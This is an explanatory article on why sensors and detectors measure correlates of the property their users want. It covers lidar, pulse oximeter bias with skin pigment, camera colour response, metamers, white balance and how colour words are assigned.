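# Proxy measurement in machine perception: why cameras and detectors respond to correlates of the property their developers want

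## What a sensor measures and what its user wants to know

A sensor turns a physical effect, such as light or pressure, into a number. Its users want to know something else, such as whether a patient has enough oxygen or whether someone is standing in a doorway, and they need an assumption to infer that from the number. Machine perception, the branch of engineering in which programs draw conclusions about the world from sensor data, depends on such assumptions at every step. When one fails, a device can work as designed and still give its user a wrong answer.

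Bill Smart, a roboticist at Oregon State University, and Cindy Grimm explained the limits of sensors to an audience of mostly non-engineers at a workshop of We Robot 2018, a conference on robots, law and policy. *Late, noisy, and wrong* (Grossman 2018) reports that Smart told them all sensors are "noisy, late, and wrong" and that "you can never measure what you want to". His example was lidar, which sends out a pulse of laser light and counts the oscillations of a crystal until the pulse returns. The device doesn't measure distance directly. An engineer infers it from the count, the speed of light and the assumption that the pulse bounced off the object of interest. The crystal limits the precision of this inference. If it oscillates a billion times a second, counting whole oscillations cannot separate two surfaces less than about 15 centimetres apart.

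Smart and Grimm had seen a cruder failure in their own art installation, which used a sensor of this type to find people's legs. It did not work in Portland, Oregon, because so many people there wore black jeans, which presumably reflected too little light for the sensor to detect their legs.

### From the property to the decision

A leg detector on a small pavement robot illustrates the steps in machine perception. Its *target property*, meaning what the developer or user wants to know, is whether a person is standing in front of the robot. The *physical effect* is the return of light from whatever surface is there. The sensor converts that light into a *reading*, the number or array of numbers it delivers, which here is a row of distances. (A camera is also a sensor, and its reading is an array of brightness values.) A program then reduces the reading to a *score*, a single number that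 rises as the row of distances looks more like a pair of legs. Engineers write the formula for the score by hand or, in most current systems, fit it to examples. The program outputs yes if the score is above a set value, the *threshold*, and no otherwise. A program that ends in such a yes or no is a *detector*. The final step is the *decision*, in which the robot stops or drives on.

Each step brings an assumption. Clothes must reflect enough light for the sensor to register. No other object as wide as a leg, such as a bollard, may stand in the way. The person must also still be there when the robot acts. Smart's "late" applies here, since every reading describes a moment that has passed. Two narrow objects at knee height are a *correlate* of a person's presence, meaning a quantity that tends to vary with the target property. If the detector responds to that correlate instead of the person,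 the correlate is its *proxy*.

A detector gives a *false positive* when it answers yes but the target property is absent, and a *false negative* when it answers no but the property is present. Suppose the robot's detector gives 1,000 answers in a day, and a person is in the way for 100 of them. The counts below are invented.

| | Person there | Nobody there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector answers yes | 80 true positives | 45 false positives | 125 |
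| Detector answers no | 20 false negatives | 855 true negatives | 875 |

*Precision* is the share of yes answers that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64%. *Recall* is the share of real cases that the detector finds, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false negative rate is the share of real cases it misses, 20%, and the false positive rate is 45 of the 900 occasions with nobody there, or 5%. Lowering the threshold changes some no answers to yes, so recall rises or stays the same while false positives increase.

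Precision also depends on how common people are on the street. If a person is present for 100 of the same robot's 10,000 answers, the same 5% false positive rate yields 495 false positives, and precision drops to about 14% with no change to the detector. The counts also depend on how the developer defines the target property. Answering yes to a shop mannequin is an error if the developer wants to detect living people, but correct if the robot only has to avoid obstacles.

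### Three faults and what averaging does to them

A bathroom scale can mislead its owner in three ways. Readings taken in a row may differ by a few hundred grams, and this random scatter is noise. The scale may also show a kilogram too much every time, which is miscalibration. Finally, suppose the owner wants to track body fat and gains muscle from weight training. The scale measures the added weight correctly, but an owner who reads it as fat is mistaken. Weight, the proxy, has risen without a matching rise in body fat, the target property, and inspecting the scale will not reveal this.

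In symbols, let T be the target property, expressed in the units of the reading. The i-th reading is then

r_i = T + b + d + e_i

where b is the calibration error, d is the gap between the measured quantity and the target property in the circumstances at hand, and e_i is noise. If the noise in different readings is independent, with a typical size (standard deviation) of σ, the average of n readings has noise of only σ/√n. Sixteen weighings shrink a scatter of 400 grams to 100. They leave b and d exactly where they were, because both enter every reading alike. The owner ends up with a steadier number that may be just as wrong, and its steadiness can pass for accuracy.

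A maker can correct miscalibration by comparing the device with a trusted reference and subtracting b. The gap d is harder to remove because it changes with circumstances. A correction worked out on one group of people may be wrong for another, and the device usually has no second signal to tell the groups apart.

### The pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter is the small clip that hospital staff put on a patient's fingertip. Its target property is arterial oxygen saturation, the percentage of the haemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen. A laboratory instrument called a co-oximeter measures this directly, but only in blood drawn from an artery. The clip estimates it from light, without a blood sample.

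According to *Pulse Oximetry*, a review of the technique, haemoglobin carrying oxygen absorbs more infrared light (at 940 nanometres) and less red light (at 660 nanometres) than haemoglobin without oxygen. Two small lamps in a pulse oximeter's clip shine these wavelengths into the finger, and a photodiode measures the light that comes through. Skin, bone and venous blood also absorb light, and early devices could not separate their absorption from that of arterial blood. Takuo Aoyagi found a way to do this in 1972. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so the part of the signal that rises and falls with the pulse should come from the arteries alone. *Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation Measured by Pulse Oximetry in Hypoxemia* explains that this method also excludes steady absorbers such as nail polish, because their absorption does not vary with the heart rate.

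The device divides the pulsing part of each signal (AC) by its steady part (DC), and then divides the result for red by the result for infrared:

R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_infrared / DC_infrared)

If the red signal swings by 1% with each beat and the infrared signal by 2%, R is 0.5. A filter over the finger that halves the red light halves both the swing and the steady level of the red signal, so R stays at 0.5. Skin pigment should act like that filter, but *Pulse oximeter bench tests under different simulated skin tones* says only that the effect of skin colour cancels "in theory".

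R must still be converted to a saturation. The Beer–Lambert law of absorption leaves out the scattering of light in tissue. *Effect of Skin Pigmentation and Finger Choice on Accuracy of Oxygen Saturation* describes how each manufacturer therefore fits a calibration curve to measurements on its own volunteers. In the original procedure, given in *Noninvasive hemoglobin sensing and imaging*, volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen until their saturation falls from 100% to 70%, and a regression on the paired values of R and saturation yields a line, saturation = a + bR. With a = 110 and b = −25, figures common in teaching examples, an R of 0.5 gives 97.5% and an R of 1.0 gives 85%.

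The curve thus summarizes data from a particular group of people, which can be small. *The Effect of Optical Crosstalk on Accuracy of Reflectance-Type Pulse Oximeter* reports calibrating each sensor design on only ten volunteers, three of them with dark skin. The reference was another company's pulse oximeter, so any error in that device could pass into the new one. Outsiders can rarely check commercial curves because manufacturers keep them secret.

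### Where skin pigment enters

The cancellation is incomplete. In experiments on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigment weakens the response of red-light absorption to changes in oxygen, so R changes less than it should. The error is largest when saturation is lowest and the patient is in most danger. On the teaching curve above, if saturation falls to 85% but R rises only to 0.8 instead of 1.0, the display shows 90%.

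Computer simulations show the same effect, though the size they give for it is doubtful. In *Monte Carlo simulation of the effect of melanin concentration on light–tissue interactions*, a true saturation of 86% came out as 87.8% for light skin and 96.8% for dark skin. That bias exceeds what clinicians observe, and the paper attributes the excess to its simplified model of tissue. A companion simulation of sensors that use reflected light, *Monte Carlo Simulation of the Effect of Melanin Concentration on Light–Tissue Interactions in Reflectance Pulse Oximetry*, produced a separate calibration curve for each of three skin tones, with correction factors of 1.21 for moderate and 2.17 for dark skin. A device that also measured pigment could therefore correct the error through calibration. In a device that uses one curve for everybody, R is a proxy whose relation to oxygen saturation changes with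 skin pigment, which the device does not measure.

In a 2020 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, physicians at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements taken within ten minutes. At their own hospital, when the oximeter showed 92 to 96%, true saturation was below 88% in 88 of 749 measurements in Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 in White patients (3.6%). Adjusting for age, sex and the state of the circulation hardly changed the figures. In older records from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for White patients. These percentages are shares of the oximeter readings between 92 and 96%, so they differ from false negative rates, which are shares of all cases of low oxygen.

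*Skin Pigmentation and Pulse Oximeter Accuracy in the Intensive Care Unit* criticizes such retrospective studies for themselves using a proxy, race in medical records, in place of skin pigment, and notes that a patient's condition can change in ten minutes. Later researchers therefore took more direct measurements. In a laboratory study with 9,763 matched readings, *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry* found that pigment, weak blood flow in the finger and the depth of the oxygen shortage all contributed to the error. American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx* (2025) reports on the EquiOx study, which followed 631 intensive-care patients in San Francisco. Oximeters often showed less than the true saturation, and American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) describes that shortfall as smaller in darker skin.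 These results seem at first to contradict the earlier findings.

A larger British study largely resolves this. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip models that England's health service had supplied for home use during the covid-19 pandemic. They collected 11,018 pairs of values from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units and measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which records reflected colour. All five models read too low at high saturations and too high at low ones. Darker skin raised readings by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points across the whole range, which reduced the error at high saturations but increased it at low ones.

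A difference of a point or so matters because the home scheme told patients to seek help at a displayed value of 94% or less, and many patients with low oxygen have values close to that line. If people whose true saturation is 92% got displayed values scattered around 93 with a standard deviation of 2, about 31% of them would see a number above 94. If the centre were 1.5 points higher, 60% would. Martin and colleagues found differences of about this size. Among patients with a true saturation of 92% or less, the share with a display above 94% ran from 1.2 to 26.9% for lighter skin, depending on the model, and from 7.6 to 62.2% for darker skin. The worst model's recall was therefore about 73% for lighter skin and 38% for darker skin. False positives were rarer with darker skin, which is why the researchers reject the unqualified statement that oximeters work worse on it. Their patients were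 critically ill, often with poor circulation in the fingers, so the figures may not apply to people at home.

Root mean square error, the usual measure of accuracy and the one standards rely on, hid the problem because it combines steady bias and random scatter as √(bias² + scatter²). With a scatter of 3 points, a bias of 1 point raises the total only from 3.0 to about 3.2. Martin and colleagues therefore found no consistent pattern by skin tone in this measure. They note that the current international standard requires data from only ten people and sets no condition on their skin tone.

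*Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, a draft guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in January 2025, proposes stricter tests. It recommends at least 150 healthy volunteers across three bands of skin tone and at least 3,000 paired measurements. No volunteer should have contributed data to the calibration curve. Total error should stay below 3%, and the bias should differ between skin-tone bands by less than 1.5 percentage points at saturations above 85% and by less than 3.5 points from 70 to 85%. Martin and colleagues think the 1.5-point limit may be too loose, because differences no larger than that produced the missed cases in their data.

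The FDA put completing the proposal among its second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, so it was still a draft in early October 2026. Even a final version would not bind manufacturers, and the 2013 guidance it would replace has a poor record. Only 25% of FDA clearance summaries since 2016 mention race, ethnicity or skin colour, according to Sleep Review's report on a study led from Johns Hopkins. Some companies are acting before the guidance is final. Philips (2026) claims that the accuracy of a newly cleared sensor differs by less than 0.5% between its light and dark skin groups at saturations of 85 to 100%, but the company does not state in its announcement how many patients with low oxygen the sensor would miss at a given threshold.

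## How a camera turns light into three numbers

A camera usually relies on light already in the scene, whereas a pulse oximeter supplies its own. For each point of the image, the camera produces three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Its user usually wants to know about an object in the scene, such as whether a jacket is red, but the numbers depend on the lamp above the jacket and the camera's colour filters as well as on the jacket itself.

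### Light, surface and sensitivity

The value that channel k records from a matte surface is

ρ_k = Σ E(λ) · S(λ) · Q_k(λ) · Δλ

where the sum runs over the wavelengths λ of visible light. E(λ) is the illumination, the power that the light source delivers at wavelength λ. S(λ) is the reflectance, the share of that light which the surface sends back, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Q_k(λ) is the channel's sensitivity, meaning how strongly the sensor responds to that wavelength through the channel's filter. Δλ is the spacing between wavelengths. Zhu (2020), in *Designing a physically-feasible colour filter to make a camera more colorimetric*, evaluates the sum at 31 points, from 400 to 700 nanometres in steps of 10. The equation leaves out noise and the highlights on shiny objects.

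The lamp's power E and the surface's reflectance S affect the camera's three numbers only through their product, E × S. The following example uses four wavelength bands instead of 31, ordered from short (blue) to long (red), and omits the constant Δλ. A white lamp with power (10, 10, 10, 10) on a red surface with reflectance (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8) sends (2, 2, 8, 8) to the camera. A reddish lamp with power (2.5, 2.5, 10, 10) on a pale grey surface that reflects 0.8 in every band also sends (2, 2, 8, 8). A camera therefore produces the same three numbers for both scenes, whatever its filters.

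Under a different light E′, a surface with reflectance E × S / E′ gives the same readings as a surface with reflectance S under light E, as long as E × S / E′ does not exceed 1 in any band. Averaging many photographs doesn't distinguish the two cases, so a program has to assume something about the light to infer the surface.

### Metamers

Even under a known lamp, three numbers cannot determine a whole spectrum. *Metamers* are different light spectra that give the same three values in a given camera or eye. Suppose camera A has the sensitivities R = (0, 0, 1, 1), G = (0, 1, 1, 0) and B = (1, 1, 0, 0) in four wavelength bands. The flat spectrum (2, 2, 2, 2) gives 2 + 2 = 4 in each channel. The spectrum (3, 1, 3, 1) gives R = 3 + 1, G = 1 + 3 and B = 3 + 1, which is also 4 in each channel. Camera B has the same green and blue sensitivities, but its red sensitivities are (0, 0, 1, 2), so it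 records a red value of 2 + 4 = 6 for the flat spectrum and 3 + 2 = 5 for the other.

| Light reaching the camera | Camera A (R, G, B) | Camera B (R, G, B) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (4, 4, 4) | (6, 4, 4) |
| (3, 1, 3, 1) | (4, 4, 4) | (5, 4, 4) |
| (4, 0, 4, 0) | (4, 4, 4) | (4, 4, 4) |

Each row differs from the one above it by (1, −1, 1, −1), a pattern that no channel of camera A responds to. Colour scientists call such a pattern a metameric black. Adding any multiple of it to a spectrum leaves camera A's reading unchanged, though no band can hold less than zero light. With 31 wavelengths and three channels, there are 28 independent patterns of this kind.

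In *Limitations of Data-Driven Spectral Reconstruction*, Fu, Souza and colleagues (2024) compare a point on a real red pepper with one on a fake, using a set of images of real and artificial food. The two points have nearly identical values, (86, 21, 10) and (86, 21, 8), although their spectra differ substantially at the red end. A neural network built to reconstruct spectra from ordinary colour images predicted almost the same spectrum for both peppers and was wrong about both. Metamers that the researchers generated artificially also caused severe errors in the other published networks they tested.

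Such networks still score very well on standard tests. One explanation Fu and colleagues consider is that the networks rely on recognizing the objects in the image. A network could learn the usual spectrum of leaves and assign it to anything leaf-shaped, but it would then be wrong about a plastic leaf. Metamers are fairly rare in everyday scenes, so tests made of such scenes seldom expose the problem. Metamers matter more for distinguishing a material from an imitation, such as a face from a mask.

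Whether two surfaces match also depends on the lamp. Suppose a lamp has power 4 in every band, and one surface has reflectance (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) while another has (0.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0.25). The surfaces reflect the first two spectra in the table, so camera A gives the same reading for both. If the lamp is twice as strong in the fourth band, camera A's red values for the two surfaces become 6 and 5. For the same reason, two pieces of cloth that match under shop lighting can look different in daylight.

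A camera with dozens of narrow channels would distinguish most metamers, which are different spectra that produce the same three numbers in an ordinary camera, but it would still record only the product of light and surface. *Color Constancy in Hyperspectral Imaging via Reduced Spectral Spaces* (2026) addresses how to estimate the light from the scene in such images.

### The Luther condition

Most photographers want colours that match what a person would see. The standard for this comes from experiments in which observers adjusted three coloured lights until the mixture matched a test light. Repeating the match for every wavelength gives three curves, the colour-matching functions, which the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) standardized in 1931. Replacing the camera's sensitivities in the equation with these curves gives three values, X, Y and Z. Two lights with equal XYZ values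 look the same to the CIE's standard observer.

Let Q be a table of the camera's sensitivities, with 31 rows for the wavelengths and three columns for the channels, and let H be the same table for the colour-matching functions. The camera satisfies the *Luther condition* if

H = QM

for some 3 × 3 matrix M. Multiplying the camera's three values by M then gives the correct XYZ values for any light whatsoever.

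*Designing Color Filters that Make Cameras More Colorimetric* (Finlayson and Zhu, 2020) sketches why no other camera can do this. Suppose some rule converts a camera's readings into correct XYZ values for every possible spectrum. Two spectra with equal readings must then have equal XYZ values, so every metameric black of the camera is also one for the standard observer. The camera and the observer each have a 28-dimensional space of metameric blacks, and because the observer's space contains the camera's, the two are identical. The columns of Q and the columns of H are all perpendicular to that space, so they span the same three remaining dimensions. Each column of H is therefore a weighted sum of the columns of Q, with the entries of M as the weights.

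In the four-band example, camera A can stand for the eye. A camera whose red channel is (0, 1, 2, 1), the sum of A's red and green channels, meets the condition. That red channel records 8 for both (2, 2, 2, 2) and (3, 1, 3, 1). Camera B fails the condition because its red channel responds to (1, −1, 1, −1), the difference between those two spectra.

### How far real cameras miss it

In *What is the Space of Spectral Sensitivity Functions for Digital Color Cameras?* (2013), Jiang, Liu and colleagues measured the sensitivities of 28 cameras by exposing each to one narrow band of wavelengths at a time. The cameras included professional models, compact cameras and a phone. Most deviated from the Luther condition, with the two industrial cameras furthest from it and Canon's models generally closer than Nikon's.

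Finlayson and Zhu measure the gap with the Vora-Value, which is based on how closely the space spanned by a camera's three sensitivities matches that spanned by the colour-matching functions. A value of 1 means the camera meets the condition. The 28 cameras average 0.918, and in the researchers' experience accurate colour measurement needs more than 0.95. Two sets of sensitivities with a high score can still disagree on some pairs of colours. Camera B scores 0.98 against camera A but gives different readings for two lights that A cannot distinguish.

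The practical effect is small for most surfaces and large for a few. Finlayson and Zhu simulated readings of 1,995 surfaces in standard daylight and converted them with the best-fitting matrix. The median error was 1.0 CIELAB unit, which is about the smallest difference a person notices. But 5% of surfaces had errors of about 5 or more, and the worst error was 19, or 26 under a yellowish lamp. They attribute these results to a Canon 5D Mark II, but Zhu lists matching averages over 102 lights for a Canon 40D, so the camera model is uncertain.

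Most errors stay small because natural reflectances vary smoothly with wavelength. Six to eight basic curves, mixed in different proportions, describe them well. If three curves were enough, a single matrix would be exact for any given lamp. Fluorescent and LED lamps can have narrow spikes in their spectra, which make their light harder to describe with a few smooth curves.

Camera makers accept the remaining error because more accurate filters would admit less light. Gao, Mantiuk and Finlayson (2024) explain in *Color-Accurate Camera Capture with Multispectral Illumination and Multiple Exposures* that filters with a wide passband admit more light, and that a good filter set also needs a conversion matrix that does not amplify noise. For example, suppose the conversion computes a value as 2R − G. For a grey surface, where R and G are equal, the result equals R, but if the noise in the two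 channels is independent and equal, the noise in the result is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2, times as large as in either channel.

Adding a filter involves the same trade-off. Finlayson and Zhu calculated the best filter to place in front of each of the 28 cameras and raised the average Vora-Value to 0.961. In their main example, the filter cut colour errors to about a third but absorbed more than 80% of the light at most wavelengths. Gao and colleagues changed the lamp instead, which works because the lamp's spectrum multiplies the sensitivities in the equation. Their specially mixed LED light reduced colour errors by 20 to 60%. Under ordinary daylight-type illumination, their camera had rendered the orange squares of a Rubik's cube bright reddish.

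Metamers for a person are therefore often not metamers for a camera. In *PEACE-TEST-PROTOCOL*, Kwon (2026) simulated a pair of inks that match perfectly for the standard observer in daylight. In the simulation, all 28 cameras in the Jiang data recorded a difference between the inks, with a median contrast of 25%. Kwon chose the inks to differ as strongly as possible in one narrow band, so ordinary materials should show less contrast. The standard observer is also an average, and all 151 people whose individual colour-matching functions Kwon used in the simulation would have noticed a difference between the inks.

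### Filling in the filter mosaic

The equation gives three values per pixel, but most sensors record only one. A mosaic of colour filters covers the sensor, usually with green over half the pixels and red and blue over a quarter each. Software in the camera estimates the two missing values at each pixel from its neighbours, so in a 12-megapixel photograph, 24 million of the 36 million values are estimates.

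The simplest method averages neighbouring readings, so a pixel between two red readings of 100 and 140 gets a red value of 120. More elaborate methods detect edges first. All of them rely on some regularity in how colour varies from one pixel to the next. Fine detail, such as a thin wire against a bright sky or the weave of a shirt, may lack that regularity, and the photograph then shows coloured fringes that were not in the scene.

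### White balance

White balance supplies the missing assumption about the light. The camera estimates the lamp's colour and divides it out, so that white objects are recorded as neutral. Researchers call this goal *colour constancy*. A classic method is *grey world*, which *RL-AWB* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists among the statistical approaches. Grey world assumes that the surfaces in a scene average to grey, so any tint in the average must come from the light. If an image averages (120, 100, 80), the camera multiplies red by 100/120 and blue by 100/80. A sheet of paper recorded as (180, 150, 120) then becomes (150, 150, 150).

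This method fails on a photograph of the open sea. Under white light the photograph might average (40, 90, 120), so the camera multiplies red by 2.25 and blue by 0.75, which turns the water grey. A small white boat at (200, 200, 200) becomes (450, 200, 150), which is orange even after the camera caps red at its maximum value. *SAFE* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists seas, skies, snow, close-up portraits and concert lighting as scenes in which one hue dominates and the numbers do not show whether it comes from the light or the surface.

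Other methods use parts of the image that reveal more about the lamp. A highlight on shiny red plastic has the colour of the lamp, because that part of the light reflects without taking on the colour of the plastic. The *SAFE* method searches for highlights among pixels that are bright and only weakly coloured. A matte scene has no highlights, and the method would probably miss a highlight under strongly coloured stage light because its pixels would be too strongly coloured.

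*RL-AWB* searches for grey surfaces. Taking logarithms turns the product of light and surface into a sum, so the light cancels out of the difference between two neighbouring pixels under the same lamp. If that difference is equal in all three channels, the surface is probably grey. But a soft shadow across a red wall also produces equal differences, because it dims every channel in the same proportion. The method discards candidates whose colour is far from the image's average, but that would not help if the wall filled the picture.

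Researchers score these methods by *angular error*. They treat the true colour of the light, e, and the estimate, ê, as arrows in a space with red, green and blue axes, and measure the angle between them:

error = arccos( ê · e / (|ê| |e|) )

*Improved Mapping Between Illuminations and Sensors for RAW Images* (2025) points out that the angle between two colours is zero if they differ only in brightness. If the true light is (1, 1, 1) and the estimate is (1.1, 1, 0.9), the angular error is 4.7 degrees. Dividing a white object's values of (200, 200, 200) by that estimate gives (182, 200, 222), a visible blue tint.

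Errors of this size still occur. Lee and colleagues report in *RL-AWB* that recent methods based on diffusion models, a type of image generator, have average errors of 4.32 to 5.22 degrees on the quarter of test images where they do worst. Scenes with one dominant colour remain hard. *SAFE* lowers the mean error on them by 10% compared with the best earlier method, but by only 5.8% on the most difficult quarter. Night scenes add sensor noise and several lamps of different colours, so no single estimate can be right across the whole image.

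Researchers measure the true light in such tests by placing a chart with grey patches of known reflectance in the scene. Lee and colleagues did this for all 700 night photographs in the collection that accompanies *RL-AWB*. The chart lets researchers measure the light instead of relying on the assumption, but a camera in ordinary use has no chart.

A wrong estimate of the light also affects the next step, where the camera converts its readings to standard colours. It does this with a matrix, and the best matrix depends on the lamp. *Illuminant-Adaptive 3D Lookup Tables for Camera Color Correction* (2026) simulated realistic errors in the estimate and found that they made the conversion less accurate. Even a perfect estimate leaves some error. In the example of the two cloths, camera A's red values under the changed lamp were 6 and 5, and multiplying both by the same factor cannot make them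 equal again.

### Tone curve and compression

Up to this point the values are roughly proportional to the amount of light. A *tone curve* then brightens dark areas relative to light ones, partly to suit the way people perceive brightness. A common approximation raises each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 1/2.2 and multiplies it by 255. A surface at 18% of the maximum is stored as 117, and a surface that reflects twice as much light is stored as 160. Anyone who reads the stored numbers as amounts of light will underestimate the difference. Surfaces too bright for the sensor to measure are all stored as 255, and no later step can separate them. Manufacturers also add their own adjustments, and many phones apply different curves to different parts of one picture, so the original proportions usually cannot be recovered from the file.

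Compression discards further detail. The JPEG format separates brightness from colour and commonly keeps only one colour sample for every four pixels, so a single red pixel among three grey ones loses most of its colour to its neighbours. The format then divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Stronger rounding makes the file smaller but the blocks more visible. The rounding is designed to remove detail that people are unlikely to notice, but a program may depend on that detail. When Fu and colleagues changed only the noise and compression of their test images, one network's average relative error rose from 17% to 46%.

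## How pixel values become colour words

An image file holds three numbers per pixel and no colour words, so a program that has to find a red jacket needs a rule that assigns a word to each combination of red, green and blue values. Programmers write such rules by hand or fit them to examples that people have labelled. Either way, people choose where red ends and orange begins, although research on many languages has found that these choices are far from random.

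### From RGB to hue

*Hue* is the position of a colour on a circle that runs from red (0 degrees) through yellow (60), green (120) and blue (240) back to red (360). Hand-written colour rules often rely on it because it stays the same when all three channels rise or fall in the same proportion. If red is the largest of the three values, as it is in reds and oranges, then

H = 60 × (G − B) / (max − min)

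where max and min are the largest and smallest of R, G and B, and the program adds 360 to a negative result. If green is largest, the formula is 60 × (2 + (B − R) / (max − min)), and if blue is largest, 60 × (4 + (R − G) / (max − min)).

Suppose a program labels hues below 20 degrees red and hues from 20 to 45 degrees orange. An object has red, green and blue values of (220, 110, 40) on a linear scale, where values are proportional to the amount of light. Its hue is 60 × 70/180, or 23.3 degrees, so the program labels it orange. A warmer lamp multiplies the three channels by 1.1, 0.8 and 0.5. The values become (242, 88, 20) and the hue becomes 60 × 68/222, or 18.4 degrees, so the program labels the same object red. White balance would prevent this only if the camera estimated the lamp's colour correctly.

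The 20-degree threshold is also meant for linear values. After the usual tone curve, the file would hold about (238, 174, 110) under the first lamp and (249, 157, 80) under the second. The hues would be about 30 and 27 degrees, so the same rule would give "orange" both times. A programmer who copies a threshold from another project has to know what kind of values it was meant for.

Hue alone is not enough to assign a colour word. A grey pixel of (101, 100, 100) has a hue of 0 and would count as red, while (100, 101, 100) has a hue of 120 and would count as green. Programmers therefore require a minimum saturation. Saturation is (max − min) / max, which is only about 1% for both pixels. Halving the values of the orange object gives (110, 55, 20), which still has a hue of 23.3, but many people would call it brown. Programmers must also choose a brightness threshold to separate brown from orange.

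### Where the boundary comes from

Pixels just either side of the threshold have nearly the same values but get different colour words. A pixel of (220, 100, 40) has a hue of exactly 20 degrees and counts as orange, while (220, 99, 40) has a hue of 19.7 degrees and counts as red. The two differ by one step in the green channel, and nothing else about the light changes at that point.

Some images do have a gap between hues. In a photo of a crate of cherries and limes, hardly any pixels have hues between those of the two fruits, so a program could find two clusters without being told about colour words. But the gap depends on what is in the crate, and a few oranges would fill part of it. Any line within the gap would sort the fruit equally well, and the clusters have no names. A person has to supply the words and, where there is no gap, the *category boundary*, the line where one label ends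 and the next begins.

A programmer can set a hard threshold at a hue of 20 degrees, so that an object is called red below it and orange above it. *Fuzzy membership* instead gives each colour a degree of belonging to several categories. Suppose membership in red falls in a straight line from 1 at 10 degrees to 0 at 30 degrees, while membership in orange rises to match. An object at 23.3 degrees is then 0.33 red and 0.67 orange. Under a warmer lamp it might become 0.58 red and 0.42 orange, which is a moderate change rather than a complete switch from orange to red. But if the program has to print a single word, it will pick the larger membership, and the word will again change at 20 degrees. The end points of 10 and 30 are also choices, though a developer can fit them to a survey. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) uses a fuzzy model called COLIBRI, whose membership curves come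 from the answers of 2,496 people.

Learned naming replaces the chosen numbers with labelled examples. A simple classifier might estimate the probability that annotators would call a hue red as

p = 1 / (1 + e^((H − h)/3))

where h is the hue at which the annotators split evenly. If h is 20, the object at 23.3 degrees gets a probability of 25% and the label orange. If other annotators split at 25 degrees, it gets 64% and the label red. The pixel is identical in both cases, and only the people differ.

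Many current systems learn colour words from the captions of web images. The people who wrote those captions were describing things and had no reason to match each colour word to a fixed range of pixel values. English speakers write "red hair" for hair whose pixels are orange, "red onion" for a purple onion and "white wine" for a yellow wine. A model trained on captions can therefore learn different colour boundaries for each kind of object.

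### What languages have in common

The boundary between colour words may seem arbitrary if programmers, annotators and caption writers all set it. Anthropologists, linguists and psychologists have tested a version of that idea by asking speakers of different languages to name the same colours.

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay claimed that every language takes its basic colour terms from the same eleven categories, which English speakers call black, white, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey. According to *Comparing Distributions of Color Words*, they counted a term as basic if it was a single word, did not name a shade of another colour, came readily to speakers' minds and applied to more than a narrow class of objects. The last criterion excludes "blonde".

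Berlin and Kay's evidence was thin. Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, list the objections: 17 of the 20 languages were written languages of industrialized societies, most were represented by a single speaker, and all the speakers lived around San Francisco and also spoke English. Berlin and Kay also judged by eye whether the categories clustered, and people readily see clusters in random points.

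The World Color Survey was a response to these criticisms. Its fieldworkers visited speakers of 110 unwritten languages, on average 24 per language, and asked each person to name the colours of 330 chips. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each as saturated as possible, plus ten neutral shades from black to white.

Kay and Regier used these data for the first objective test. They placed the centre of each colour term in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match perceived differences. For every term, they found the nearest term in each other language and added up the distances. To estimate the total expected by chance, they rotated all of each language's terms together around the hue circle by a random angle, which preserved the language's internal structure but removed any agreement between languages. In 1,000 such simulations, the total never fell as low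 as in the real data (P < 0.001). English terms also lay near the common centres. On average, 153 speakers' term centres fell on each of the eleven chips that represent the English terms, against 61 on each of the other chips.

The test concerned the centres of categories, and Kay and Regier accept that boundaries differ. Most languages in the survey have one word for green and blue, and almost all lack separate words for pink and orange. Speakers of these languages usually group orange with yellow. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* gives Zuni, a language of the American Southwest, as an example. A classifier trained on labels from Zuni speakers would not separate orange from yellow, but it would still separate both from red. Other languages divide colours more finely than English, as Italian does in using *azzurro* and *blu* for what English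 speakers call blue.

### The relativist replies

Debi Roberson, Ian Davies and Jules Davidoff, by contrast, argued from their work on Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, that each language sets its own colour boundaries, subject only to loose constraints such as that a category may not consist of separate patches. On their view, the "best example" of a colour is the middle of whatever region the language has marked off. Regier, Kay and Cook (2005) summarize their case in *Universal Foci and Varying Boundaries in Linguistic Color Categories*. Berinmo speakers use one term for most of green, blue and blue-purple and another that runs from yellow into part of green. They remember colours better across Berinmo boundaries than across English ones, while English speakers show the reverse.

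If best examples were only the middles of colour categories, they should agree across languages no better than the middles do. Regier and colleagues compared the World Color Survey with Berlin and Kay's languages and found that best examples agreed more closely than middles, with a total distance about 12% smaller. They then built a model that starts from five best examples in Berinmo, surrounds each with a bell-shaped curve and gives every colour chip the label of the highest curve. It reproduced the Berinmo name for 90% of chips, or 84% when the starting points came from the worldwide data. However, the researchers had fitted the widths of the five curves to the same Berinmo answers, and they concede that a reasonable fit may therefore be unsurprising.

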